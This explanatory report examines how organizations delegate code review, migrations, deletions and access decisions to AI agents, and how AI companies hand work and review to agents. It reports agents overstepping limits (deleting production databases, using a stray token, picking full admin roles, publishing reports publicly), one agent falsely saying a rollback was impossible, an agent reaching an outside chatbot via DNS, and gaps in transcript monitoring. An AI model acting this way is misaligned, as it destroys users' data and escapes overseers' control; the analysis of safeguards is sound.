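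One agent reviewing another can therefore satisfy the rule for low-risk changes if the reviewer has its own account, the author can't alter the reviewer's instructions, and a second person controls those instructions. Ona's policy covers the last condition. Agent review isn't enough for changes to payments, access controls or the approval rules themselves, because one person acting alone is most dangerous there. Companies should require a second person for these changes, as Stripe does for all of its agents' changes.

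Intercom holds the engineer who ships a change accountable for it, whether a person or an AI agent approved it. It expects that engineer to watch the change go live and be ready to roll it back. The rule is sensible, although an engineer who has not read the code may struggle to recognize a fault.

### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

In March 2026, newspapers reported that Amazon had responded to outages by adding a human approval step for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it added no such step.

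The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports on a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers on 10 March. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers need sign-off from someone more senior. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Earlier that month, Amazon's website and shopping app had gone down for nearly six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) republished the story under a headline that presented the sign-off requirement as a new policy.

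Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said only one of the incidents under discussion involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the meeting was a routine weekly review.

Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon said junior and mid-level engineers are not required to get senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. This denial covers existing requirements as well as new ones, so the two accounts can't be reconciled by supposing that the rule was already in place. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, the newspaper may have misread the note, or Amazon's denial may be wrong. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation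 is correct.

The note changed before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the Financial Times saw two versions, and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI from the later one. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, credits the report of the deletion to CNBC. The edit might have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing detail, but it concerns the cause of the outages and does not show whether the sign-off rule took effect.

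Better evidence supports the claim that Amazon tightened its checks in some form. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" with temporary "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail business. The reset could apply to these changes whether or not engineers used AI to write them, which would fit Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI. Separately, Amazon says its cloud division made peer review mandatory for production access after an interruption in December 2025.

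Amazon is therefore a poor example of a company that requires senior sign-off for AI-assisted work. The reported rule would also have been hard to apply. The engineer who followed the outdated advice had used an AI tool, but the incident involved no AI-written code, and it's unclear whether that counts as an AI-assisted change. At Intercom, where agents drive over 93% of pull requests, the same rule would require senior engineers to approve almost every pull request, including documentation fixes.

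## Migrations, deletions and access rights

Even companies that let software approve code changes tend to have people decide whether to change a database's structure, delete data or grant access. Vercel sends changes that affect data integrity or security to a human reviewer, and the repair agents from Microsoft and AWS do not delete resources. Rolling back code doesn't restore lost data, and someone given access can delete data before anyone revokes that access.

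Agents have deleted production data anyway. In the best-documented cases, nobody seems to have decided that the agent could do it.

### Splitting an address field

Suppose the online shop stores each delivery address in one database field and now wants separate fields for street and city. One command could restructure the whole table, but a mistake would affect every customer at once. Careful teams migrate in stages and keep the old data until they have checked the new version.

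| Stage | What changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add | The database gets empty street and city fields, and the shop starts saving new addresses in both forms | Release the previous code and remove the new fields |
| 2. Copy | A job fills the new fields for existing customers | Clear the fields and run the job again |
| 3. Switch | The shop reads the new fields but still saves both forms | Go back to reading the old field, which is up to date |
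| 4. Stop | The shop no longer saves the old form | Rebuild the old field for every address entered since |
| 5. Remove | The database drops the old field | Restore it from a backup, without later entries |

Undoing the migration is easy up to stage 3. From stage 4 it gets a little harder with every order, and stage 5 destroys the original record. Rejoining street and city would recover most addresses, but not those that the job split wrongly. If the job lost the flat number from "Flat 2, Mill House, York", the old field held the only correct copy. The shop should therefore delay stage 5 until its monthly reports have run, because a report that still needs the old field won't fail until then.

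Copying can also interrupt service, because a database may lock a table while a job changes it. Claude Code Lab's *Claude Code Database Migration Guide for Production Teams* warns that a migration can succeed on a tiny test database but hold an unsafe lock on a table with millions of rows. The shop might be unable to take orders for a while, though it would lose no data.

An agent could reasonably carry out the first three stages under ordinary code review, with the data's owner deciding on the last two. That arrangement depends on keeping the writing of a migration separate from running it. *Codex CLI for Database Schema Migrations* (Vaughan, 2026) lists commands for two popular database tools, Drizzle and Prisma. Drizzle has separate commands for generating and applying a migration, but Prisma's development command does both, so an agent asked only to write a migration could change a database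 by picking the wrong command.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a platform on which an agent builds and runs software for users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it and had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the code. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." The agent deleted the production database anyway.

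Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this should never be possible. The platform had let the agent reach the live database when it was supposed to be working only in development. Lemkin's freeze appears to have been only an instruction to the agent, with nothing outside the agent to enforce it.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin reported in posts reproduced by LatestLY that it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding recoverable data. After a bad deletion, someone should check with the platform's staff or in its documentation what data can be recovered, because the agent may be wrong about that too.

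Fortune (2025) lists Replit's changes: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent can't touch live code. Separating the databases would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, one region in mainland China had an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times later reported that an AI agent had caused the interruption, while Amazon blamed user error.

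The newspaper's account relies on four people familiar with the matter. According to the summary in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer using it, with the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need the second person's approval that such changes would normally require.

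Amazon attributed the event to "a misconfigured role" and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting.

The newspaper's account and Amazon's are mostly compatible. The newspaper's sources say Kiro chose the deletion, and Amazon doesn't deny this in its public reply, which explains why the deletion was possible.

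The sources may have seen what the agent did, but readers can't tell how close they were to the event. Amazon has access logs and an internal review that could settle what caused the outage, but it has published neither. It also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the access settings. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but gives no figures. An overly broad role makes a deletion possible without making it likely, and an engineer with the same role might never have thought of deleting the environment.

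It's also unclear whether someone had switched off Kiro's default request for authorization or someone approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody approved the deletion itself.

The newspaper also reported a second incident. Amazon said the claim that it affected AWS, its cloud division, was entirely false. But a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident took place elsewhere in Amazon, so a second incident does seem to have occurred.

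### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it happened like this:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch.
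2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is the storage that holds a database at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. To do that it needed a token, a stored credential, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The agent sent one deletion command to Railway's API, which didn't ask for confirmation.
5. The volume held production data and its backups. The newest other backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old.

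The deletion took nine seconds. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason led to it, so this explanation is weaker evidence than the command itself, which Crane and Railway have both published.

Railway's version comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and differs on several points.

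| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Nothing warned that it could delete volumes, and Railway offers no way to restrict tokens | It covered the whole account; narrower tokens existed, but the choice wasn't obvious |
| The command | A single request could destroy production data | The API treated it like a request from any authenticated script; the dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo it |
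| The backups | They were in the same volume and went with it | Railway also kept disaster backups off-site, but the deletion made backups look unavailable |

Customers could limit a token to a single project and environment, as Railway says, but not to particular operations such as managing domains, as Crane says. If the token was for production domains, limiting it to production might still have left it able to delete the production volume. In a later support thread, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, the accepted answer was that Railway still had no read-only tokens.

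Railway's chief executive blamed both a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully permissioned token and an old part of the API that lacked delayed deletion. The company already knew the delay was missing. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, as its documentation stated.

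PocketOS was luckier. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data on the Sunday, after Crane had complained publicly. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive confirm that this happened within 30 minutes of the two connecting. Until then PocketOS ran on the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway customers in general couldn't have counted on such a recovery, given the answer antjanlaban received.

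### Intended and effective delegation

Intended delegation is the set of decisions an organization has chosen to give an agent, while effective delegation is the set the agent can carry out with every permission and credential it can reach, regardless of its instructions.

| Incident | What people meant to delegate | Where the power to delete came from | A check that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
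| Replit | Building software, with each change shown first | The platform's link between development and production | Separate databases |
| AWS | Resolving an issue, by the newspaper's account | An engineer's role, broader than expected | A second person's approval |
| PocketOS | A routine task in staging | A stored token that Crane had made for web domains | A delay before deletion |

The founders' accounts leave little doubt that nobody had delegated the deletions in the Replit and PocketOS cases. The AWS case is less certain because an engineer may have approved the deletion. But Amazon's explanation implies that the company hadn't meant to give that engineer so much authority, which the agent inherited.

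The decision that mattered most at PocketOS was about access, and a person made it well before the incident. The token created for web domains could also delete a database, and saving it in a file gave that power to any program that could read the file. The shop could make the same mistake. Its register lists the agent's account as unable to delete production data, but the agent could still delete it if an engineer keeps a powerful hosting token on the laptop where the agent runs.

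An agent may not have to look for credentials. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that picked up the production database's address from a settings file in its working folder. The company had restricted its official pipeline to two safe database commands, but the agent was working outside that pipeline. To find out what it has in effect delegated, an organization should therefore list the credentials an agent can read on each machine and check what each one allows.

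Sometimes a person grants production access without foreseeing a deletion. On 28 July 2026, a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair the database of a personal website. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares database versions using a disposable "shadow database", which Prisma wipes on every run. The agent gave the command the address of the live database instead. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that the wipe affected all 22 tables. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) adds that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

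People can make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a Railway customer, azarapersi, reported running the same kind of command against the live database of a working business. A rule requiring approval for anything called "delete" would have missed both cases, because the command is called "diff".

### Reducing what an agent can destroy

Narrow credentials deal with the problem most directly. A leftover copy of AWS Ops Agent's single-operation credentials would be of little use. Railway now steers customers toward a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, stores none on disk and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach. This reduces the potential damage, but an agent can still damage any project it has write access to.

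Backups help only if the agent can't delete them along with the original. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and that only copies stored outside the volume survive if it is deleted. A customer can also pay to archive every database change and restore the data to the minute before a bad migration. Restoring creates a second database next to the first, so staff can compare the two before switching. Railway advises customers to practise a restore and record how long it took and how old the copy was. Monitoring that only confirms that a backup ran, as on Ferris and Bonilla's healthcare platform, doesn't replace a practice restore.

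In November 2026, a backup that Claude couldn't reach also saved a professor's law notes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. The professor recovered them from Dropbox's version history.

AWS's remedy was to require a second person's approval for production access. Crane likewise wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message. Typing the name wouldn't work well, since an agent can do that too. A text message to a phone the agent can't access is much better, provided the person who receives it knows what the volume contains.

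Some tools leave out the dangerous command altogether. Older versions of Prisma had a reset command that wiped the database, and suggested running it when something went wrong. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma 8 has neither a reset command nor a shadow database. Its migrations also run only if the database is at the exact version they were written for. Madden argues that warnings fail to stop agents because the error message often names the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task uses that option.

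Prisma 8 still has an option that accepts destructive changes, although it now covers only those in the current plan. An agent could presumably use it. Prisma also labels each step of a migration as additive, widening, data or destructive, which may be more useful for delegation. The shop's pipeline could let additive steps through after ordinary review and stop every destructive step until the data's owner approves it. That rule would not catch stage 4 of the address migration, though, because that stage changes the shop's code and not the database's structure.

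Madden also concedes that no tool can stop an agent that holds the production credentials from connecting to the database directly. Prisma plans to sell a service that runs migrations remotely, so that neither the agent nor the developer needs those credentials. Prisma has a clear commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning holds for any such service, including one a company builds itself.

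### What a 48-hour recovery window changes

After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave deletions through its API the same 48-hour delay as deletions in its dashboard. The aim, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, is to prevent an agent from wiping out data in a single request. When someone deletes a volume, Railway queues it for permanent deletion and emails a restoration link to the account holder.

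Until this change, a person had to judge the deletion before the command ran, because nobody could promise to undo it. Now the agent's command only makes the volume unavailable, and a person has two days to decide whether to restore it. That decision is easier because anything that depended on the volume has probably failed by then, whereas someone approving the deletion in advance would have to predict those failures.

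However, permanent deletion is still the default, so it goes ahead without a human decision if nobody reads the email. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, and a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed quickly and alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but an archive of old invoices could be permanently deleted over the same weekend without anyone noticing.

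The delay also protects the data but doesn't keep the service running. If an agent deletes the volume behind the shop's checkout, customers can't pay until someone restores it. A person should still approve deleting any volume in use, but the shop could reasonably delegate deleting unused ones. It could let its agent delete volumes that no service has used for 30 days, only from Monday to Wednesday, and make the data's owner responsible for reading the emails. Railway's tokens don't allow such fine limits, so the shop would have to keep the token in a separate program that accepts only these requests.

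The window doesn't cover every way to lose data on Railway, either.

| Operation | What can bring the data back | Decision to keep for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an unused volume | The restoration link, for 48 hours | Whether to restore it before the window closes |
| Delete a volume in use | The same link, after an outage | Whether to delete it at all |
| Wipe a volume but keep it | Only a copy stored elsewhere | Whether to wipe it |
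| Drop tables inside the database | A backup or change archive, if the customer had set one up | Whether to drop them |

In a reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), Railway distinguishes wiping from deleting and says only deletion has a grace period. The customer who ran the Prisma command lost tables inside a volume that still existed, so there was no deleted volume to restore. The customer had no backups, and Railway's support bot replied that the company couldn't recover the data.

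### Three actions Anthropic's reviewer stopped

Anthropic uses auto mode for its own work with Claude Code. It has described three actions that the automated reviewer stopped before they took effect, and in each the agent went beyond a task that someone had given it:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs running together on a cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors from AI training jobs in progress.
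- Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. It chose a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account.

Anthropic says that Claude then found a safer way or asked the user. The examples are good evidence that such attempts happen, even at the company that makes the model. But Anthropic chose them to promote auto mode, and they don't show how many harmful actions the reviewer missed. They also suggest that Anthropic had in practice delegated more to Claude than it intended, unless some other control would have stopped the actions.

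The billing request is the clearest example of an access decision that an organization could partly delegate. Software can easily check that a grant is narrow and expires after a day. A request for read-only access never justifies full administrative control, so a fixed rule could block that level of access without a model judging the agent's intent.

### Why a list of incidents gives no failure rate

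In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Cross adds that the agent had been told to modify only a test copy, but that a Windows folder link led it to misread where that copy ended. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) described a report that an agent had erased the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

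The most systematic count is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data-security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to companies, 188 of them with no outside attacker, and classified 65 as deletions or destruction of code. Their three main categories contain 218 incidents, which matches neither 344 nor 188, and they don't explain the difference.

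The count also repeats errors in the public record, where early news stories tend to spread further than corrections. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, although Crane and Railway both say they recovered it. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which was partly written by AI, still mentions permanent data loss in the Replit case.

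Even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often agents could have deleted something and didn't. If the 65 cases came from 10 million sessions in which agents could reach important data, about one session in 154,000 ended in a reported deletion. If they came from 100,000 sessions, the rate would be about one in 1,500. Cyera found a sharp rise from December 2025, after only 27 cases in the previous 11 months, but it links the rise to companies adopting coding agents. If use grew faster than incidents, agents became safer per session even though the number of reported incidents rose.

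The number of failures is uncertain too. Companies have little reason to disclose a deletion they managed to undo. In *Poll*, the programmer Sutter reports regularly hearing from people in different industries about agents that unexpectedly deleted production data, which suggests that many cases never reach an incident database. But a dramatic mistake by an agent may attract more attention than the same mistake by a person.

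Surveys do provide rates, but often as a share of organizations rather than of agent actions. Claw Times reports that in a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 445 professionals, commissioned by the agent-governance company Zenity, 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. If each organization's agents had taken 75,000 actions, with a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding their permissions each time, about 53% of organizations would have seen it happen at least once. The same figure could result if agents took fewer actions but exceeded their permissions at a much higher rate.

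An organization can log every deletion, migration and access grant that its own agents attempt, including those that a control blocked. The log could show, for example, that an agent attempted 400 such operations in a quarter and that three went beyond its task, figures that no public database can provide.

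## What AI companies delegate in their own work

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have delegated more of their own work to agents than any other organization that publishes figures. Their agents write code, run experiments and monitor training runs, the long computations in which a model learns. Large training runs are expensive, and a released model may reach millions of people, so decisions to start a run or release a model are at least as important to an AI company as checkout changes are to the online shop.

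*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, brings together most of the published figures. Apollo tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour. The paper tracks three transfers from people to agents: doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. According to the paper, the companies have almost finished handing over the work, are quickly handing over the review, and still leave the most consequential decisions to people.

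Apollo Research has a commercial interest in the subject. It is building a monitoring tool for coding agents and expects AI safety to become a large market (Apollo Research, 2026). Its report asks the US government to set a standard for what AI companies disclose about delegating work to agents, with independent checks. Such a standard could increase demand for Apollo's services. The figures come from the AI companies themselves, so Apollo's interest is more likely to affect its conclusions than its numbers.

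### Doing the work

| Company | Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 90% | November 2026 | Merged code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | About 30,000 | August 2026 | Agents doing research and engineering at any one time |
| Anthropic | 26%, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" |
| OpenAI | 5.7, up from 3.1 in mid-August | November 2026 | Agent workdays per human workday in its research organization |

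Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a widely shared post about an earlier version of this figure, which is a share of code, not of engineers. The figure also does not show who asked for the code, who reviewed it or who decided to merge it.

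Having AI write most of the code does not speed up research proportionally. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, when Claude already wrote a "large majority" of merged code, Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

OpenAI's 3.1 figure measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI adds up the hours that agents run, including helper agents that other agents start, and divides by eight. A researcher who keeps six agents running for 7.6 hours each uses 45.6 agent-hours, or 5.7 workdays. Hours spent on failed attempts count as much as hours spent on successful ones. Fortune nevertheless told readers, in its introduction to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), that agents do three days' work for every one that researchers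 do. OpenAI repeats the figure in *the work now within reach*, an essay on what businesses can gain from AI, so the number also helps it sell agents.

Success rates are more informative, and they vary a lot by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. The division is similar among Anthropic's customers, whose agents monitor systems largely alone but deploy fixes under closer direction.

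Agents also need help with the longer tasks they complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### What it means for Claude to lead

The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which uses a scale of automation levels (AL) from the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Anthropic's figures depend mainly on the difference between AL3 and AL4.

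Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing duplicate web pages from the training data improves a model. At AL3, "AI collaborates", the agent does large chunks of the work under close direction. It might write the filter and run a test, while the researcher chooses the settings and puts the results together. At AL4, "AI leads", the researcher asks the question and the agent does most of the rest, from writing the filter to reporting the result. The researcher still supervises and corrects the agent and approves its work.

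Anthropic classifies more than 90% of its AI research and development as AL3 or above, and reports no measured part of it at AL5. Claude leads 26% of the work, which is the AL4 share, leaving more than 64% at AL3. So in August most of the work still involved close human direction, although the AL4 share was growing very quickly.

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the growth in the 26% figure to mean that companies increasingly hand over important decisions such as safety assessments and releases. That doesn't follow, because a person approves the output at AL4, and the scale rates how people and agents do a task, not who may authorize its consequences. An agent could lead an experiment that a person had to authorize, or only collaborate on a change that goes live without approval. Later in their report, Pistillo and colleagues conclude that people still control the consequential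 decisions.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report levels for each type of task and to identify any line of research that agents lead throughout, because an average doesn't show how the agent-led tasks are distributed. If a company had four equal lines of research, a 26% share could mean that agents led about a quarter of the tasks in each, or all the tasks in one and almost none in the others. In the second case, one line of research would already run with people only supervising.

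### Fifty transcripts a week

Apollo's report estimates that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. For Anthropic, the estimate starts with software that reads transcripts of what agents did and flags roughly 100,000 a week for possible harmful behaviour. Other AI systems filter and summarize the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50.

1. Fifty out of 100,000 means that people read one flagged transcript in 2,000.
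2. The software flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags imply between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week.
3. Fifty out of 50 million is 0.0001%, and fifty out of 100 million is 0.00005%.

The summary's figure of "less than 0.01%" is thus cautious, because the number behind it is much smaller. The figure is also consistent with OpenAI's reports, which imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' transcripts went on to further review.

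However, the estimate covers only one kind of review, in which people read transcripts that safety software has selected. It leaves out checks by the researcher who directs the agent, the colleague who reviews its pull request and whoever approves the result. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes pull-request reviews among the measures that can block a harmful action, but none of those reviews count toward the 50. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This doesn't prove that people read the work carefully, but it makes it unlikely that they see almost none of it.

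The estimate is also limited because the flag rate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and because a transcript may record one short request or a whole day's work.

The percentage is also a poor measure of safety monitoring, because the 50 transcripts are not a random sample. Reading 50 could be enough if the filters reliably pick out the most serious cases. But at a hypothetical rate of one serious case per thousand flagged transcripts, there would be 100 such cases a week, and people would miss at least half of them. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its summarizing and human review steps, so nobody outside the company can tell what the other 99,950 transcripts contain.

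Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in agents' work, such as a backdoor in a code change, and counting how many get past both automated and human reviewers. Apollo has run similar tests on automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company has published such a test of the people who review the work after the automated reviewers do.

People must also act on what they read. In one case OpenAI disclosed, an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Almost all of the delay came after the review began, though the case may not be typical because OpenAI chose to publish it.

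### Decisions that remain with people

According to OpenAI, people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what coding agents produced up to August, according to the company's analysis. Pistillo and colleagues find that the most consequential decisions at AI companies rest with senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists, the officers responsible for safety policies, and safety committees.

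One such decision became public in September 2026, when Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Agents may have helped build or test the model, but an executive explained the decision to shelve it.

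OpenAI had also interrupted training that summer, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on. It then paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that some training environments would stay paused until the company could review them manually.

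When a company pauses a project, someone still has to decide how to use the computing power this frees. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved most of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Whoever reallocates computing power therefore has considerable influence over what a company builds next. This supports Apollo's proposal that companies disclose how much computing power agents may allocate to experiments without asking.

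It's less clear which decisions the companies have promised to keep for people. Anthropic wrote in a November 2026 filing with the US financial regulator that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but it has not said which ones. The shop's register lists deletions and access grants as decisions for people only. An AI company could publish a similar list for training runs, releases and changes to monitoring.

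### Judging evidence that agents prepared

People deciding whether to release a model rely on test results that agents now help produce. Pistillo and colleagues describe agents generating test data and environments, then summarizing, filtering and analysing the findings. The decision-maker may therefore read one agent's summary of another agent's tests of a third model. If all three systems share a blind spot, the summary can look thorough and still omit the main problem.

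In February 2026, Anthropic warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand or rely on a model's help with tasks that affect the integrity of evaluations.

Pistillo and colleagues also cite an Anthropic trial in which each person had an AI agent that the experimenters had covertly assigned to favour one option. People chose that option 86% of the time. The result is worrying, but Pistillo and colleagues don't report how often people would have chosen it without an agent. The agents would have changed few decisions if that figure were 80%, but many if it were 40%.

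The shelved release suggests that people can still reach an unwelcome conclusion from such evidence, but in that case the tests found a problem. A harder test of independent judgment would be whether decision-makers notice when a model's results look good because an agent designed weak tests.

Outside reviewers can provide some of the missing independence. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which cited a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its size and the framing of its questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The error is small, but a single answer can matter in a small survey, and someone who read only the summary couldn't have found it.

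Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. How much this helps will depend on what the evaluators can check and publish. According to Pistillo and colleagues, redactions covered most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive independent assessment so far, and a planned check on computing power for safety work was dropped partway through. Anthropic's August risk report also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment, but this review is not independent.

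### Whether decisions will follow work and review

Apollo expects companies to delegate decisions too, because each transfer of work to AI makes the remaining human steps a greater constraint on speed. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that delegating more of its development work to AI speeds it up. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the relevant arithmetic in 1967 for computers that split up a calculation. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents can do 90 days of that work ten times as fast. The project then takes 19 days, including 10 days of human work. Faster agents can't bring it below 10 days, so any further large gain has to come from the human work.

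Competition adds to the pressure to automate research. Anthropic has argued that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound into a lasting lead. Another reason, according to OpenAI, is that agents could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI.

This reasoning applies better to frequent decisions than to rare ones. A person who approves every experiment may hold up hundreds of agents a day. A committee that spends two days on a release every two months causes little delay by comparison, and a mistake could do a lot of damage. Companies will therefore probably let agents choose experiments well before they let them approve releases. An early sign is an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and setting the direction was the only meaningful role left to a person.

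Apollo's dates are less convincing. Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies expect to complete the transfer between 2027 and 2028, with completion defined as agents developing their successors without human direction, review or authorization. They cite two sources. In the first, its September publication, OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it describes a system that works "under human supervision" and says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. The second is a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who also co-wrote Anthropic's own publication, which calls such self-improvement "not inevitable".

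Apollo has also broadened its definition of handoff. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defined it as people giving significant decision-making power to AI systems. The November report also counts the handoff of work and review, which is much further along. Under the May definition, handoff would have barely begun.

The companies may also choose to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist has said he hopes for a slowdown, as Kahn reports, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to pace its development. Both companies gave up weeks of training time in 2026 to tighten their controls, but a company that fears losing its lead may find a longer pause hard to sustain.

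### Reasons an ordinary firm may delegate less

Other companies face some of the same pressure. Vercel has merged code much faster since it let software approve low-risk changes, though people still write the review rules. Like AI companies, many organizations may well delegate work first and decisions last.

AI companies may delegate more work to agents than other organizations do. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. At $600 a day, an ordinary firm would pay about $138,000 a year for each employee, assuming 230 working days. OpenAI runs its own models, so its actual costs may be lower.

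AI companies also employ people who know how their models tend to fail and can retrain a model or build a monitor when a model misbehaves. The shop can change its agent's permissions or switch to another product, but it can't retrain the underlying model. It also has less to gain from speed, because restarting its servers faster doesn't help it build a better agent.

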